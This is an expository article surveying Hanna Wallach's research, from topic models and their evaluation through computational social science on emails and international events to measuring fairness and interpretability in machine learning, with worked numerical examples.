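# Hanna Wallach's research: from topic models to fairness and the measurement of AI systems

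## Finding themes in text: topic models and how to check them

Hanna Wallach is a machine learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. Wallach first built statistical models that find themes in large collections of text, later applied such models to social processes, and then turned to fairness in machine learning and the evaluation of generative AI. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), Wallach described doing a PhD with David MacKay at the University of Cambridge, making a three-month visit to the University of Pennsylvania that ended up lasting years, and then taking a postdoctoral post. The Cambridge thesis dates from 2008. By 2009 Wallach was at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst, and around 2010 joined its faculty as one of four founding members of its Computational Social Science Institute. Wallach moved to Microsoft in about 2013 or 2014, soon after the New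 York laboratory opened, and by late 2025 was a vice president and distinguished scientist there.

Three terms recur throughout this work. A concept is something abstract that someone wants to measure, such as fairness or the coherence of a theme. A measurement instrument is the set of procedures and tools used to measure it, such as rating guidelines or a scoring formula. Validity is how well the instrument measures what its users want it to measure. There are several types of validity, which matter most in the later work on fairness.

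Models of text immediately raise the question of validity because, as Wallach pointed out in a *Research Statement* from about 2012, there is no set of known, "true" topics to compare with the ones a model produces.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over words. The most influential version is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It describes an imaginary way of writing a document:

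1. Draw the document's topic proportions, say 70% genetics and 30% research funding.
2. For each word position, draw one topic according to those proportions.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's distribution, in which "gene" might have a probability of 2% and "grant" almost none.

The model contains only lists of word probabilities, and a reader adds labels such as "genetics" and "research funding" afterwards. Analysts run the procedure backwards, using the words to infer the topics, the proportions and the topic that each word came from. These are all latent variables, meaning that nobody observes them.

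Wallach's papers mostly do this by Gibbs sampling. The program gives every word an arbitrary topic, then goes through the collection thousands of times, redrawing the topic of one word at a time while holding the others fixed. The chance of drawing a topic is proportional to how common the word is within the topic, multiplied by how common the topic is within the document. Suppose the word "bank" appears in a document with nine other words, six of them in topic A and three in topic B, and the model adds one to each count so that no topic has a count of zero. "Bank" makes up 1% of topic A and 3% of topic B. The weights are then 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 for A and 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 for B, so "bank" goes to B with a probability of about 63%. Over many passes, words that often appear in the same documents tend to end up in the same topics.

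LDA ignores word order, so it is called a "bag-of-words" model. Wallach (2006), in *Topic Modeling*, added some word order by combining the topic model with a bigram language model, which predicts each word from the one before it. In the combined model, a word's probability depends on both its topic and the previous word. On two collections of 150 documents each, it predicted text better than either a bigram model without topics or a topic model without word order. Function words such as "the" and "of" also dominated its topics less. The collections were tiny, however, and another weakness in the predictive result was found three years later.

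### What to assume before seeing the text

Function words were a common problem. In slides for a talk, *topic models*, Wallach gave the user's complaint as "Help! All my topics consist of 'the, and of, to, a ...'". Users usually delete such "stop words" beforehand. In a collection of machine learning papers, the topics then fill up with "data", "model" and "results", so the user has to write another list by hand and risks deleting meaningful words.

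In *Rethinking LDA* (2009), Wallach, Mimno and McCallum looked for the cause in the model's priors. A prior is a probability distribution that represents a model's assumptions before any data come in. LDA has one prior over the topic proportions of documents and another over the word distributions of topics. Both are Dirichlet distributions. A Dirichlet prior has a base measure, which gives the average proportions to expect, and a concentration parameter, which sets how closely individual documents or topics follow that average. A symmetric prior has a uniform base measure, so every topic, or every word, is equally likely in advance. Most researchers used symmetric priors for both and set the concentration parameters by rule of thumb.

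The effect shows in the formula for the next topic in a document. If topic t has already occurred N(t) times among the document's N words, its probability is

(N(t) + α·m(t)) / (N + α)

where α is the concentration and m(t) the topic's share of the base measure. With fifty topics and a symmetric prior, every m(t) is 0.02. An asymmetric prior allows one topic a large share in all documents, and the model learns the shares from the text.

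The experiment compared four models, one for each combination of symmetric or asymmetric priors over topics and symmetric or asymmetric priors over words. Wallach and colleagues ran each model on 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, 1,768 *New York Times* articles and 540 newsgroup postings, with 25 to 100 topics and five runs per setting. They left the stop words in the patent abstracts to test the priors under harder conditions.

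An asymmetric prior over topics helped, but an asymmetric prior over words did not, and it did very badly on the news articles and the newsgroups when the prior over topics was symmetric. With fifty topics, switching only the topic prior from symmetric to asymmetric raised the log probability per word on the patents from −6.91 to −6.62, which makes each word, together with its topic, about a third more probable. On the other two collections the gain was 0.03, or roughly 3%. The patents were the only collection that still had its stop words. With the asymmetric topic prior, the model put "the a of to and is in" in a separate topic, leaving others such as "carbon nanotubes nanotube catalyst", whereas with symmetric priors the same stop words appeared in nearly every topic shown.

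Wallach and colleagues explain why an uneven prior helps over topics but not over words. Topics should differ from one another, and a shared, uneven prior over words pulls them all towards the word frequencies of the whole collection. But some groups of words occur in almost every document, and an uneven prior over topics lets the model put those words in topics of their own that are common throughout the collection.

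The same prior also made it easier to choose the number of topics. When the number rose from 25 to 100, 80% of the words in the largest of the original topics stayed together in seven topics, whereas under symmetric priors they spread over many more. Wallach and colleagues concluded that it is safer to use too many topics than too few. Optimizing the prior directly gave much the same results as the full Bayesian calculation, and took under 30 minutes on the patents instead of more than four hours.

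Wallach's later *Research Statement* describes the finding as a significant improvement in the "semantic coherence" of topics. That goes a little beyond the 2009 experiments, which measured probabilities and stability. The 2009 paper printed sample topics for readers to judge, but nobody rated them in the experiments.

### Letting the data set the number of clusters

Bayesian nonparametric models let the number of groups grow with the data. They still make assumptions about group sizes, as Wallach, Jensen and colleagues (2010) set out to show in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*. The usual prior is the Dirichlet process. After N items, the next one joins an existing cluster of size n with probability n/(N + θ) and starts a new cluster with probability θ/(N + θ), where θ is again a concentration parameter. Larger clusters are therefore more likely to gain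 members, a property known as "rich-get-richer". The alternative is the uniform process, which biologists had used to group DNA patterns and which ignores cluster size. With K clusters so far, the next item joins any given cluster with probability 1/(K + θ) and starts a new one with probability θ/(K + θ).

Take ten items in clusters of 8, 1 and 1, with θ = 1:

| Where the next item goes | Dirichlet process | Uniform process |
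|---|---|---|
| The cluster of 8 | 8/11 | 1/4 |
| Each cluster of 1 | 1/11 | 1/4 |
| A new cluster | 1/11 | 1/4 |

The expected number of clusters among N items grows like θ log N under the Dirichlet process and like √(2θN) under the uniform process. For a thousand items and θ = 1, that is about 7 clusters compared with about 45.

The uniform process has a drawback that earlier users had overlooked. The probability of a grouping depends on the order in which the items arrive. Suppose three items form a pair and a singleton, with θ = 1. If the pair arrives first, the probability is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the singleton arrives between the two members of the pair, the probability is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Under the Dirichlet process, the probability is 1/6 in both cases because order has no effect. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, and it makes computation much simpler.

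To see how much the loss matters in practice, Wallach and colleagues shuffled 1,000 patent abstracts into 5,000 orders. Reordering changed the probability of a clustering far less than rerunning the clustering program did. They then trained on the 1,000 abstracts and tested on 200 others. The uniform process gave the unseen abstracts a higher probability than the default prior did at every value of θ they tried, and it produced more clusters. This is good evidence that the default prior fit these patents poorly. But it comes from a single collection, and a patent analyst may not find the better-fitting clusters more useful.

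### Held-out likelihood

Much of the evidence so far rests on one measure, held-out likelihood, which is the probability that a trained model gives to documents outside its training data. It requires no labels or human judges. But nobody can compute it exactly, because it is a sum over every possible assignment of topics to words. A 100-word abstract and 200 topics give 200¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Researchers estimate it instead, and Wallach, Murray and colleagues tested the estimators in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (2009).

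The harmonic mean method was a popular way to estimate the probability of a new document under a topic model. It draws many plausible topic assignments for the document, calculates the probability of the words under each, and takes the harmonic mean of the results. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values, so the harmonic mean of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.001 is about 0.003. An accurate estimate therefore requires drawing the rare assignments under which the words are very improbable. A sampler that favors plausible assignments almost never draws these, so the estimate is too high.

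Wallach and colleagues compared the estimators on fifty held-out documents from each of five collections, two of them synthetic. Their reference was annealed importance sampling, a slow method that moves towards the answer through 10,000 intermediate steps. Given about the same computing time, the harmonic mean method wildly overestimated on all five collections. Simpler sampling methods usually underestimated. The paper lists Wallach's own 2006 article among those that had relied on the harmonic mean, so the predictive gain reported in that article is less reliable than it appears.

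Two replacements did well. One adapts a method by the statistician Siddhartha Chib. The other, from Wallach's thesis, goes through a document from left to right and estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, averaging over several simulated topic histories. It did better than the Chib-style method on all three real collections. It also exposed an error in the reference method on some long newsgroup posts, where the two agreed only after the reference method's steps were doubled to 20,000.

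The practical danger is that researchers will compare models wrongly. When Wallach and colleagues corrupted a known set of topics by mixing in random ones, two of the common estimators understated how much worse the corrupted model was. They concluded that bad estimators can change the outcome of model comparisons. Their experiments support this conclusion but do not quite demonstrate it, because the team did not rerun a published comparison and find a different winner.

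### Coherence scores and their critics

Even an accurate estimate of held-out likelihood measures only how well a model predicts unseen text, and people who read topics want something else. Work on a map of research grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed this, because the biomedical experts kept disagreeing with the modellers about which topics were good. Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) collected data on these disagreements in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*. They fitted 500 topics to 300,000 grant and journal abstracts. Two experts from the NIH's neurology institute picked the 148 topics closest to their field and rated 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad.

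The experts also labeled flawed topics by type of problem. In a "chained" topic, a shared word links two separate ideas. For example, "fatty" and "nucleic" both go with "acids" but have little to do with each other. "Intruded" topics mix unrelated sets of words or contain a few strays, "random" ones make almost no sense, and "unbalanced" ones combine very general terms with very specific ones. The most common problems were chained topics, with 23 cases, and intruded topics, with 21.

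Words from different ideas seldom share a document, and the automatic score builds on that. For the M most probable words of a topic, v₁ to v_M in descending order,

C = Σ (m = 2 to M) Σ (l = 1 to m − 1) log [ (D(v_m, v_l) + 1) / D(v_l) ]

where D(v) is the number of documents that contain word v, and D(v, v′) the number that contain both words. Scores closer to zero are better. One poor topic began with "aging", "lifespan" and "globin". "Aging" occurred in 487 documents, 53 of which also contained "lifespan", so that pair adds log(54/487), or −2.2. "Globin" never occurred with either word, which adds log(1/487) = −6.2 and log(1/122) = −4.8. The two pairs with "globin" do most of the damage.

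Mimno and colleagues compared the coherence score with the expert ratings using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good topic scores higher than a randomly chosen worse one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The coherence score reached 0.87. Topic size reached 0.79, making it a crude but decent guide, since small topics tend to be bad. Pointwise mutual information, a related co-occurrence measure, reached only 0.64. The experts had rated eighteen of the twenty topics with the best coherence scores as good. The one bad topic among them combined "cortex" and "fmri", which mean different things but scored well because they often appear together.

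Word intrusion did worse than the formula here, even though it relies on human judgment. In this test, people see a topic's top words plus one that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. Ten more experts took the test on the same topics. One bad topic chained cannabinoids to an unrelated receptor, but it passed because eight of the ten correctly identified "virus" as the intruder.

Mimno and colleagues next built a topic model that favours coherence directly, and its average coherence score rose. Because optimizing for a score can make it a less reliable measure of quality, they asked the experts again to rate 200 topics from the new model and standard LDA, without telling them which model each topic came from. The score still predicted bad topics, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two models. The topics improved less clearly than the score, since the share of bad topics fell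 only from 16.5% to 13.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Later researchers mostly did not go back to the experts. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues reviewed forty papers on topic models built with neural networks. All forty claimed better coherence, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Most used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which scores pairs of words by how much more often they occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. Earlier studies had shown that NPMI agrees with human judgement, but they had tested older models such as LDA. About three in four papers did not state which collection of text they had used to count the pairs.

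NPMI may also be misleading for neural topic models. Many of them draw on word representations that already encode which words occur together, so they can score well without describing the documents any better for a reader. On a set of Wikipedia articles, a neural model averaged 0.256, compared with 0.156 for LDA. One of the neural model's best topics, "spore basidia spores mycologist hyphae", scored 0.456, while LDA's "album band music song released" scored 0.285. Both topics are coherent, and it is hard to see what a reader gains from the difference of 0.17.

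Hoyle and colleagues then tuned LDA and two neural models under the same conditions, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, and asked crowdworkers to rate topics and spot intruders. NPMI showed differences between the models that the human judgements did not. The result counts most directly against NPMI, which uses a different formula from the 2011 score and is related to the measure that had already done poorly with the NIH experts. But the 2011 score has the same limit. It was validated only on LDA and one close variant, using biomedical abstracts, so a researcher who uses it on another kind of model has to check it against readers' judgements again.

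## Measuring social processes from emails and event records

By the end of the PhD, Wallach had lost interest in analysing text for its own sake. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Wallach explained that people write to convey something to someone, and that this social side of text was the attraction. In TWIML's 2019 interview *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, Wallach described starting during the postdoc to study who interacts with whom, as well as what they say.

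The job at UMass Amherst suited this interest. The founders of the university's Computational Social Science Institute came from computer science, statistics, political science and sociology. Computational social science uses computational and statistical methods to answer social scientists' questions, and according to Wallach it only began to emerge as a discipline around 2008 or 2009. Wallach worked mostly with political scientists, often on government transparency.

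Wallach had expected to love the job and was surprised not to. There was no single cause, and Wallach still enjoyed the research. After spending a summer asking people in many kinds of jobs about their daily lives, Wallach applied to several companies. Of these, only Microsoft Research offered the chance to continue the same research. Its New York laboratory also had a strong computational social science group, which included the sociologist Duncan Watts.

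### From a question to a model

Wallach's *Research Statement* of about 2012 defines a complex social process as people or groups interacting to achieve goals that often conflict. Such a process has structure (who interacts with whom), content (the information involved, especially text) and dynamics (how both vary across time and place). Researchers can sometimes use one of these to fill gaps in another. For example, if they cannot observe who influences whom in politics, they may find traces of that influence in documents.

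A project typically started with a social scientist's question. The researchers found data on structure, content or dynamics, and built a model with latent variables, such as the subject of an email. They then inferred those variables and compared the results with what they knew from other sources. The statement lists three possible goals for a model, which are finding unknown patterns (exploration), learning why something happened (explanation), and filling in missing or future data (prediction). Exploration and explanation seldom have a known right answer, so Wallach also used prediction to test models built for other purposes.

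In the 2025 podcast, Wallach described most of this work as helping social scientists "measure abstract contested concepts". The statement written at the time hardly uses that language. It mentions measuring the quality of models and cites a paper that Wallach wrote with the political scientist Justin Grimmer and others on "measuring expressed priorities in political texts", but otherwise the stated aim is to understand and reason about social processes. Wallach therefore seems to have started describing the whole programme as measurement later, although the description fits some of the projects well. For example, Grimmer, Wallach and their co-authors analysed 19,000 press releases by members of the US House of Representatives and concluded that ideologically extreme members dominate policy debates, which required measuring both extremity and dominance.

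### Who writes to whom, and about what

A manager may email some colleagues about budgets and others about road signs, but a diagram of the whole email network doesn't show who discusses which topic. In *Topic-Partitioned Multinetwork Embeddings* (2012), Krafft, Moore and colleagues, including Wallach and the political scientist Bruce Desmarais, introduced a model to separate the network by topic.

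The model treats the words of an email much as LDA does. It also gives each topic its own map, on which every person has a position. When someone writes an email on a topic, the probability that a particular colleague is among the recipients is

p = σ(b − d)

where d is the distance between the two people on that topic's map and b sets how freely people write to one another about the topic. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. With b = 2, the probability is 73% at a distance of 1 and about 5% at a distance of 5.

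Most emails mix topics, so for each possible recipient, the model picks one word of the email at random and uses the map for that word's topic. Suppose seven of an email's ten words belong to a topic about signs and three to a topic about scheduling, with b = 2 for both. A colleague at a distance of 1 from the sender on the signs map and 5 on the scheduling map receives the email with a probability of 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 53%. The program fits the model by sampling, as with LDA, but also redraws each person's positions on the maps. As a result, people who often write to each other about a topic tend to end up close together on its map.

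These maps also address a problem with network diagrams. Analysts often fit a statistical model and then draw the network with separate layout software, which can place people side by side for reasons unrelated to the model. The maps instead show the same distances that the model's formula uses.

Krafft and colleagues used public records from New Hanover County, North Carolina, that included the complete mailboxes of thirty department managers for February 2011. They analysed the 1,739 emails that the managers had sent to one another. When they hid the recipients of about a tenth of these emails, their model predicted the hidden recipients better than three existing network models did, and it also did better on emails from the energy company Enron. Its topics scored about as well as LDA's on the 2011 coherence formula, though the expert ratings behind that formula did not cover this kind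 of model. The 1,000 networks they simulated from the fitted model closely matched the real one on three of four statistics, including how much pairs of managers corresponded.

The team then examined four topics, which Wallach (2013), in *Machine Learning for Complex Social Processes*, also used to illustrate how communication patterns can differ:

| Name chosen by the researchers | Most probable words | Who writes to whom |
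|---|---|---|
| Meeting Scheduling | meeting, march, board, agenda, week | Separate groups that follow the county's official divisions |
| Public Signage | change, signs, sign, process, ordinance | Separate groups that mostly ignore the divisions |
| Broadcast Messages | fw, fyi, bulletin, summary, week | A connected network with more contact within divisions |
| Public Relations | city, breakdown, information, give | Mostly one cluster of many departments |

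The scheduling map agrees well with outside knowledge, since the two assistant county managers are at the centres of groups that match their own divisions. The signage map could be useful to the county, which may want to put groups in touch if they work on the same subject without writing to each other.

### Relations among countries

Databases of international events record that one country did something to another on a certain date. From a news sentence about Turkish jets bombing targets in Syria, for example, a program extracts "Turkey, Syria, Fight" and the date. These records list only pairs, while many theories of international relations concern groups of countries. With Schein, Blei and Paisley (2015), Wallach developed a way to infer the groups in *Bayesian Poisson Tensor Factorization for Inferring Multilateral Relations from Sparse Dyadic Event Counts*. A tensor is a table with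 more than two dimensions, in this case sender, receiver, type of action and time. The model's formula is

ŷ(i, j, a, t) = Σ (k = 1 to K) S(i,k) × R(j,k) × A(a,k) × T(t,k)

The left side is the expected number of times country i takes action a towards country j in period t. The right side adds up K components, each a recurring pattern of relations. For component k, S is the sender's activity, R the receiver's, A the weight of the action type and T the component's activity in that period. Because the formula multiplies the four numbers, a component adds little if any of them is close to zero. Under the model, the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with mean ŷ.

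Suppose there are two components, and we want the expected number of times the United States consults Japan in a certain month. The first component contributes 2 × 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 6 and the second contributes 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3, for a total of 6.3. If the first component's activity falls from 1 to 0.1 the next month, the expected count drops to 0.9, and the chance of no recorded consultations rises from 0.2% to 41%.

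As with LDA, the priors matter. The usual way to fit such a model is to repeatedly multiply each number by a correction. When most of the table is empty, a number can reach zero, and multiplication can never raise it again. Schein and colleagues used priors that favour values near zero but allow a few large ones. These priors also add a small constant at each step, which keeps numbers from getting stuck at zero.

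One of the two databases, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), held six million events among 249 countries and territories from 1995 to 2012. With twenty types of action and 216 months, the table had about 268 million cells, and only 0.54% of them contained any events. The other, the Global Database of Events, Location, and Tone (GDELT), supplied 26 million events from 1990 to 2007. Programs had extracted the events in both databases from online news, so the counts depend partly on what journalists choose to cover.

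Schein and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of the months. In the other months, they hid the events among the 25 most active countries and predicted them from the rest of the table. On ICEWS, the average error was 1.99 events per cell, compared with 8.37 for the same Poisson model without priors and 34.4 for a method that minimizes squared errors. On GDELT, the corresponding errors were 8.94, 15.5 and 52.5. When they hid the less active part of the table instead, the three methods performed about equally well.

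Many of the components were easy to recognize. In one from GDELT, the most active countries were the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. They mostly consulted each other or stated an intention to cooperate, and their activity increased in 2003, when the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons began. A component from ICEWS peaked in October 2001, the month of the invasion of Afghanistan. A Central Asian group appeared in both databases, which is some evidence of reliability, although both rely on news reports.

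### Naming a pattern after finding it

In both projects, people named the patterns after the model found them. The label "Meeting Scheduling" is hard to dispute, but "Public Relations" is less obvious from the words "city", "breakdown", "information" and "give", though Krafft and colleagues add that the topic includes communication with news agencies.

Schein and colleagues sometimes needed a web search to name the components their model found in the event data. To find unusual episodes, they fitted the model to two-year periods and ranked the components by how concentrated their activity was in time. The top component for 2011 and 2012 involved Ecuador, the United Kingdom and Sweden in June 2012. The first result of a web search for those countries and that month was a Wikipedia page about the WikiLeaks editor Julian Assange, who had sought asylum in Ecuador's London embassy. The explanation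 is convincing because the combination of countries is unusual and the dates match.

However, finding an article that explains a component is too easy to serve as a general test. Schein and colleagues generally found one by searching for the component's top countries and peak date. Searches for randomly chosen countries and dates might often turn up a plausible article too, but the team did not report trying any.

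Accurate predictions do not show that the patterns' names are right, since every predicted count would stay the same if someone renamed the Assange component "trade dispute". The tests on hidden data are good evidence that the patterns are real, but the names need separate evidence. For instance, experts could name the patterns without seeing the researchers' labels. In the work on press releases, experts did evaluate competing models to help choose one that suited the research question.

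A topic's name can also affect what people do. The words "change", "process" and "ordinance" in the "Public Signage" topic might equally suggest changes to local rules in general, so a county that relied on the label could try to coordinate the wrong work.

### An experiment with public records

To study local government more widely, Wallach and Desmarais requested managers' emails from all 100 counties in North Carolina. They also used the requests to test whether a county is more likely to release records if it knows that other counties have done so. *Transparency by Conformity* (ben-Aaron, Denny and colleagues, 2017) describes this field experiment, in which the researchers chose the possible cause in advance and could easily observe the outcome.

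Collins reports in *How the Pressure to Conform Could Make Governments More Transparent* that the team first wrote to 40 counties, and eight complied. It then sent similar requests to the other 60, adding for half of them a note that named the eight counties that had already complied. Of the counties that received the note, 35% released emails, compared with 21% of the others. Those that received it also responded a few days earlier on average. By the end, the team had over half a million emails from 25 counties.

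With about thirty counties in each group, the gap of 14 percentage points amounts to only about four counties. A simple comparison of the two rates has a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The cause of any effect is also uncertain. ben-Aaron and colleagues proposed that the note both creates competitive pressure and reassures officials that the release is legal, so the difference between the groups cannot show how much of the effect is conformity.

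A larger experiment found the opposite effect. For *Can Social Pressure Foster Responsiveness?* (2020), Moy sent records requests to 1,400 city executives across all fifty states. A message about their peers made them 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to respond, while an appeal to their duty to the public had no detectable effect. City executives may react differently from the county governments in Wallach and Desmarais's study, but Moy's result is a good reason to doubt their advice to tell agencies when others have already complied.

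### Prediction and explanation

Wallach discussed what this kind of work requires in *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, a 2014 talk at a workshop on fairness in machine learning. The talk covered data, questions, models and findings, according to Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. Wallach warned that large collections of data may contain smaller groups "for which average-case statistical patterns may not hold".

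By 2018 Wallach had developed this into a broader argument that computational social science is more than computer science applied to social data. Computer scientists usually want to predict, while social scientists usually want to explain, and Wallach had often overheard each side wondering how the other's work counted as research. For many predictions, why a model works doesn't matter, so the model can be a black box with millions of parameters. Explanations concern causes, so researchers must be able to connect the parts of the model to a theory. In Wallach's view, researchers often build predictive models to replace human reasoning, but they build explanatory models to inform it.

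Computer scientists also often work with large datasets that nobody collected for a particular question, while social scientists often use small ones collected for a specific purpose. Wallach objected to applying black-box prediction to large records of everyday life, because the errors affect people and an average can hide who they are. A model that is always right for 90% of people and right half the time for the other 10% is still 95% accurate overall. Wallach therefore called for interpretable models even when the goal is prediction, along with detailed error analysis, estimates of uncertainty and collaboration with social scientists.

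This argument covers two goals, prediction and explanation. The earlier *Research Statement* also included exploration, which was the main purpose of the email model and a major use of the event model. Neither model tests a causal explanation, so the contrast between prediction and explanation does not describe Wallach's own work very well.

Some of Wallach's colleagues at Microsoft Research made a stronger case for prediction. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Hofman, Sharma and Watts argued that social scientists had often ignored how accurately their explanations predict. They called for better standards for evaluating predictions and for treating accuracy and interpretability as complementary. Prediction is useful mainly because it can prove an explanation wrong, whereas people can find a plausible story for almost any outcome after the fact. Hofman and colleagues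 also asked how predictable social outcomes can be in principle. If a song's success depends largely on chance, for example, even a correct theory will predict it poorly.

Wallach's *Research Statement* endorses the political scientist Philip Schrodt's view that explanatory models need predictive tests, and both the email and event models went through such tests. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) later proposed ways to combine the two approaches. Prediction could also help researchers check the name they give a pattern, if they derive the prediction from that name. For example, if a component represents the Six-Party Talks, it should be more active around the rounds of negotiation than between them. Researchers could write down the dates of the rounds before looking at the component, then check whether its activity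 rises around those dates.

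## Measuring fairness: what the numbers stand for

The 2014 workshop at which Wallach warned about patterns that hold only on average also changed the direction of Wallach's research. On Microsoft Research's podcast, Wallach recalled leaving it with a plan to spend about one day a week on fairness, accountability and transparency. The time kept growing, and in early 2018 Wallach became co-chair of an internal Microsoft working group on fairness and began working with the company's engineers and policy staff as well as its researchers.

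In the 2019 TWIML interview, Wallach objected to talk of unfair algorithms, because people make decisions at every stage of building a system and any of those decisions can cause harm. For example, Boston once used an app that detected potholes from the movements of drivers' iPhones. In 2011 iPhone owners were mostly affluent and lived in certain neighbourhoods, so the choice of phone affected which streets appeared to need repair. Wallach wanted teams to ask at the outset "who does this take power from, and who does this give power to?" and thought the right decision was sometimes not to build the system.

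Researchers at the time concentrated on numbers for comparing a system's results across groups, such as the share of loan applicants it wrongly rejects. They usually called these fairness metrics, but Wallach called them parity metrics because they leave out justice, due process and other parts of fairness. Wallach had helped develop a method for training classifiers to satisfy a chosen parity metric while staying accurate. In 2018 Wallach's group took on an intern, Kenneth Holstein, to design user interfaces for tools of this kind, such as Fairlearn.

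### Asking practitioners

Holstein began by asking people in industry how they used such tools, and the answers were so unexpected that the group dropped its original project. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) instead reports interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 teams at 10 companies, followed by a survey of 267 more.

Many of the teams worked on chatbots, web search or tutoring software, where there is often no single decision to compare across groups. Only 23% of the respondents who were asked said it was at least "very" accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests, though these figures are rough because only about 70 people got those questions. One search team had tried to change its image results for "CEO", which showed mostly white men. The team then learned from user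 studies that many people considered such changes unethical manipulation, a reaction that a parity metric would not have detected.

To calculate a parity metric, a team also has to know which group each person belongs to, and many teams did not know this. Rules on US school data, for instance, typically bar companies from collecting pupils' race or gender. A team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it. Interviewees worried that such guesses would introduce new biases.

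The third mismatch concerned data. Academic researchers usually treated the training data as fixed and adjusted the model, whereas 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over data collection. Among those whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. Some teams changed the product instead. When an image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, its developers replaced both labels with "healthcare professional".

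Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had received bad press, so the interviewees may have cared about fairness more than most. The study is therefore good evidence of the obstacles willing teams face, but weaker evidence of how common each obstacle is across the industry.

### Testing whether simpler models help people

Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a colleague in New York, had also noticed that many papers called a model interpretable without saying to whom or for what purpose. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treated interpretability as a latent property. Researchers have to study it indirectly, by varying the features that supposedly produce it and measuring what people then do.

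Wallach and her colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, after registering their hypotheses. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. In the main design, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The models made practically the same predictions, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

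People who saw the formula of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. In the first experiment, those who saw the formula also reported more confidence in the model, so a questionnaire alone would have suggested a benefit that did not appear in their behaviour.

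Showing participants the formula even did harm when the model was badly wrong. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, so the team could calculate the "weight of advice", which measures how far people move towards a prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, the formula did not make people worse at correcting mistakes.

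Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment they warned half of the participants about it. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model when they had not been warned, but had no significant effect when they had. This fits information overload, although they did not measure attention directly. All four experiments used members of the public, linear models and one task, so the results may not carry over to doctors or judges.

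### Concepts and their stand-ins

In the podcast, Wallach said that the interpretability work kept raising the question of how to measure "squishy" human concepts. Abigail Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Michigan, and Wallach took up that question for fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which they presented at a conference in 2021.

Many computer systems deal with concepts that nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Developers therefore operationalize such a concept, meaning they turn it into something they can calculate from observable data. People easily start to treat this stand-in as the concept itself. According to Jacobs and Wallach, many of the harms that fairness researchers study come from mismatches between the concept and its stand-in.

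Measuring even something as simple as height involves assumptions. A reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often and by more than women do. Averaging those reports leaves an error that differs by gender.

Jacobs and Wallach propose two kinds of check. One is reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. The UK's Universal Credit system counted the wages a person received within a one-month window as their monthly income. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. The developers could have found the problem by moving the window and checking whether the calculated income stayed the same. In New York, a model that rated teachers by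 changes in their pupils' test scores gave one experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

A reliable instrument can still give the same wrong answer every time, so the other check is validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven types:

| Type of validity | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | A teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not |
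| Content | Does the instrument cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Income alone leaves out the wealth, education and occupation that also determine socioeconomic status |
| Convergent | Do the measurements agree with validated measurements of the same concept? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant | Do they track other concepts only as far as the concepts are related? | A measure of socioeconomic status should not match gender perfectly |
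| Predictive | Do they predict related things that the instrument did not use? | Height should partly predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Do they support interesting hypotheses about the concept? | People with lower socioeconomic status should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measurements? | Teachers "teach to the test" to raise their scores |

Content validity requires researchers to say which understanding of the concept they are using, choose the right observable properties, and combine them in a way that matches how they relate to the concept.

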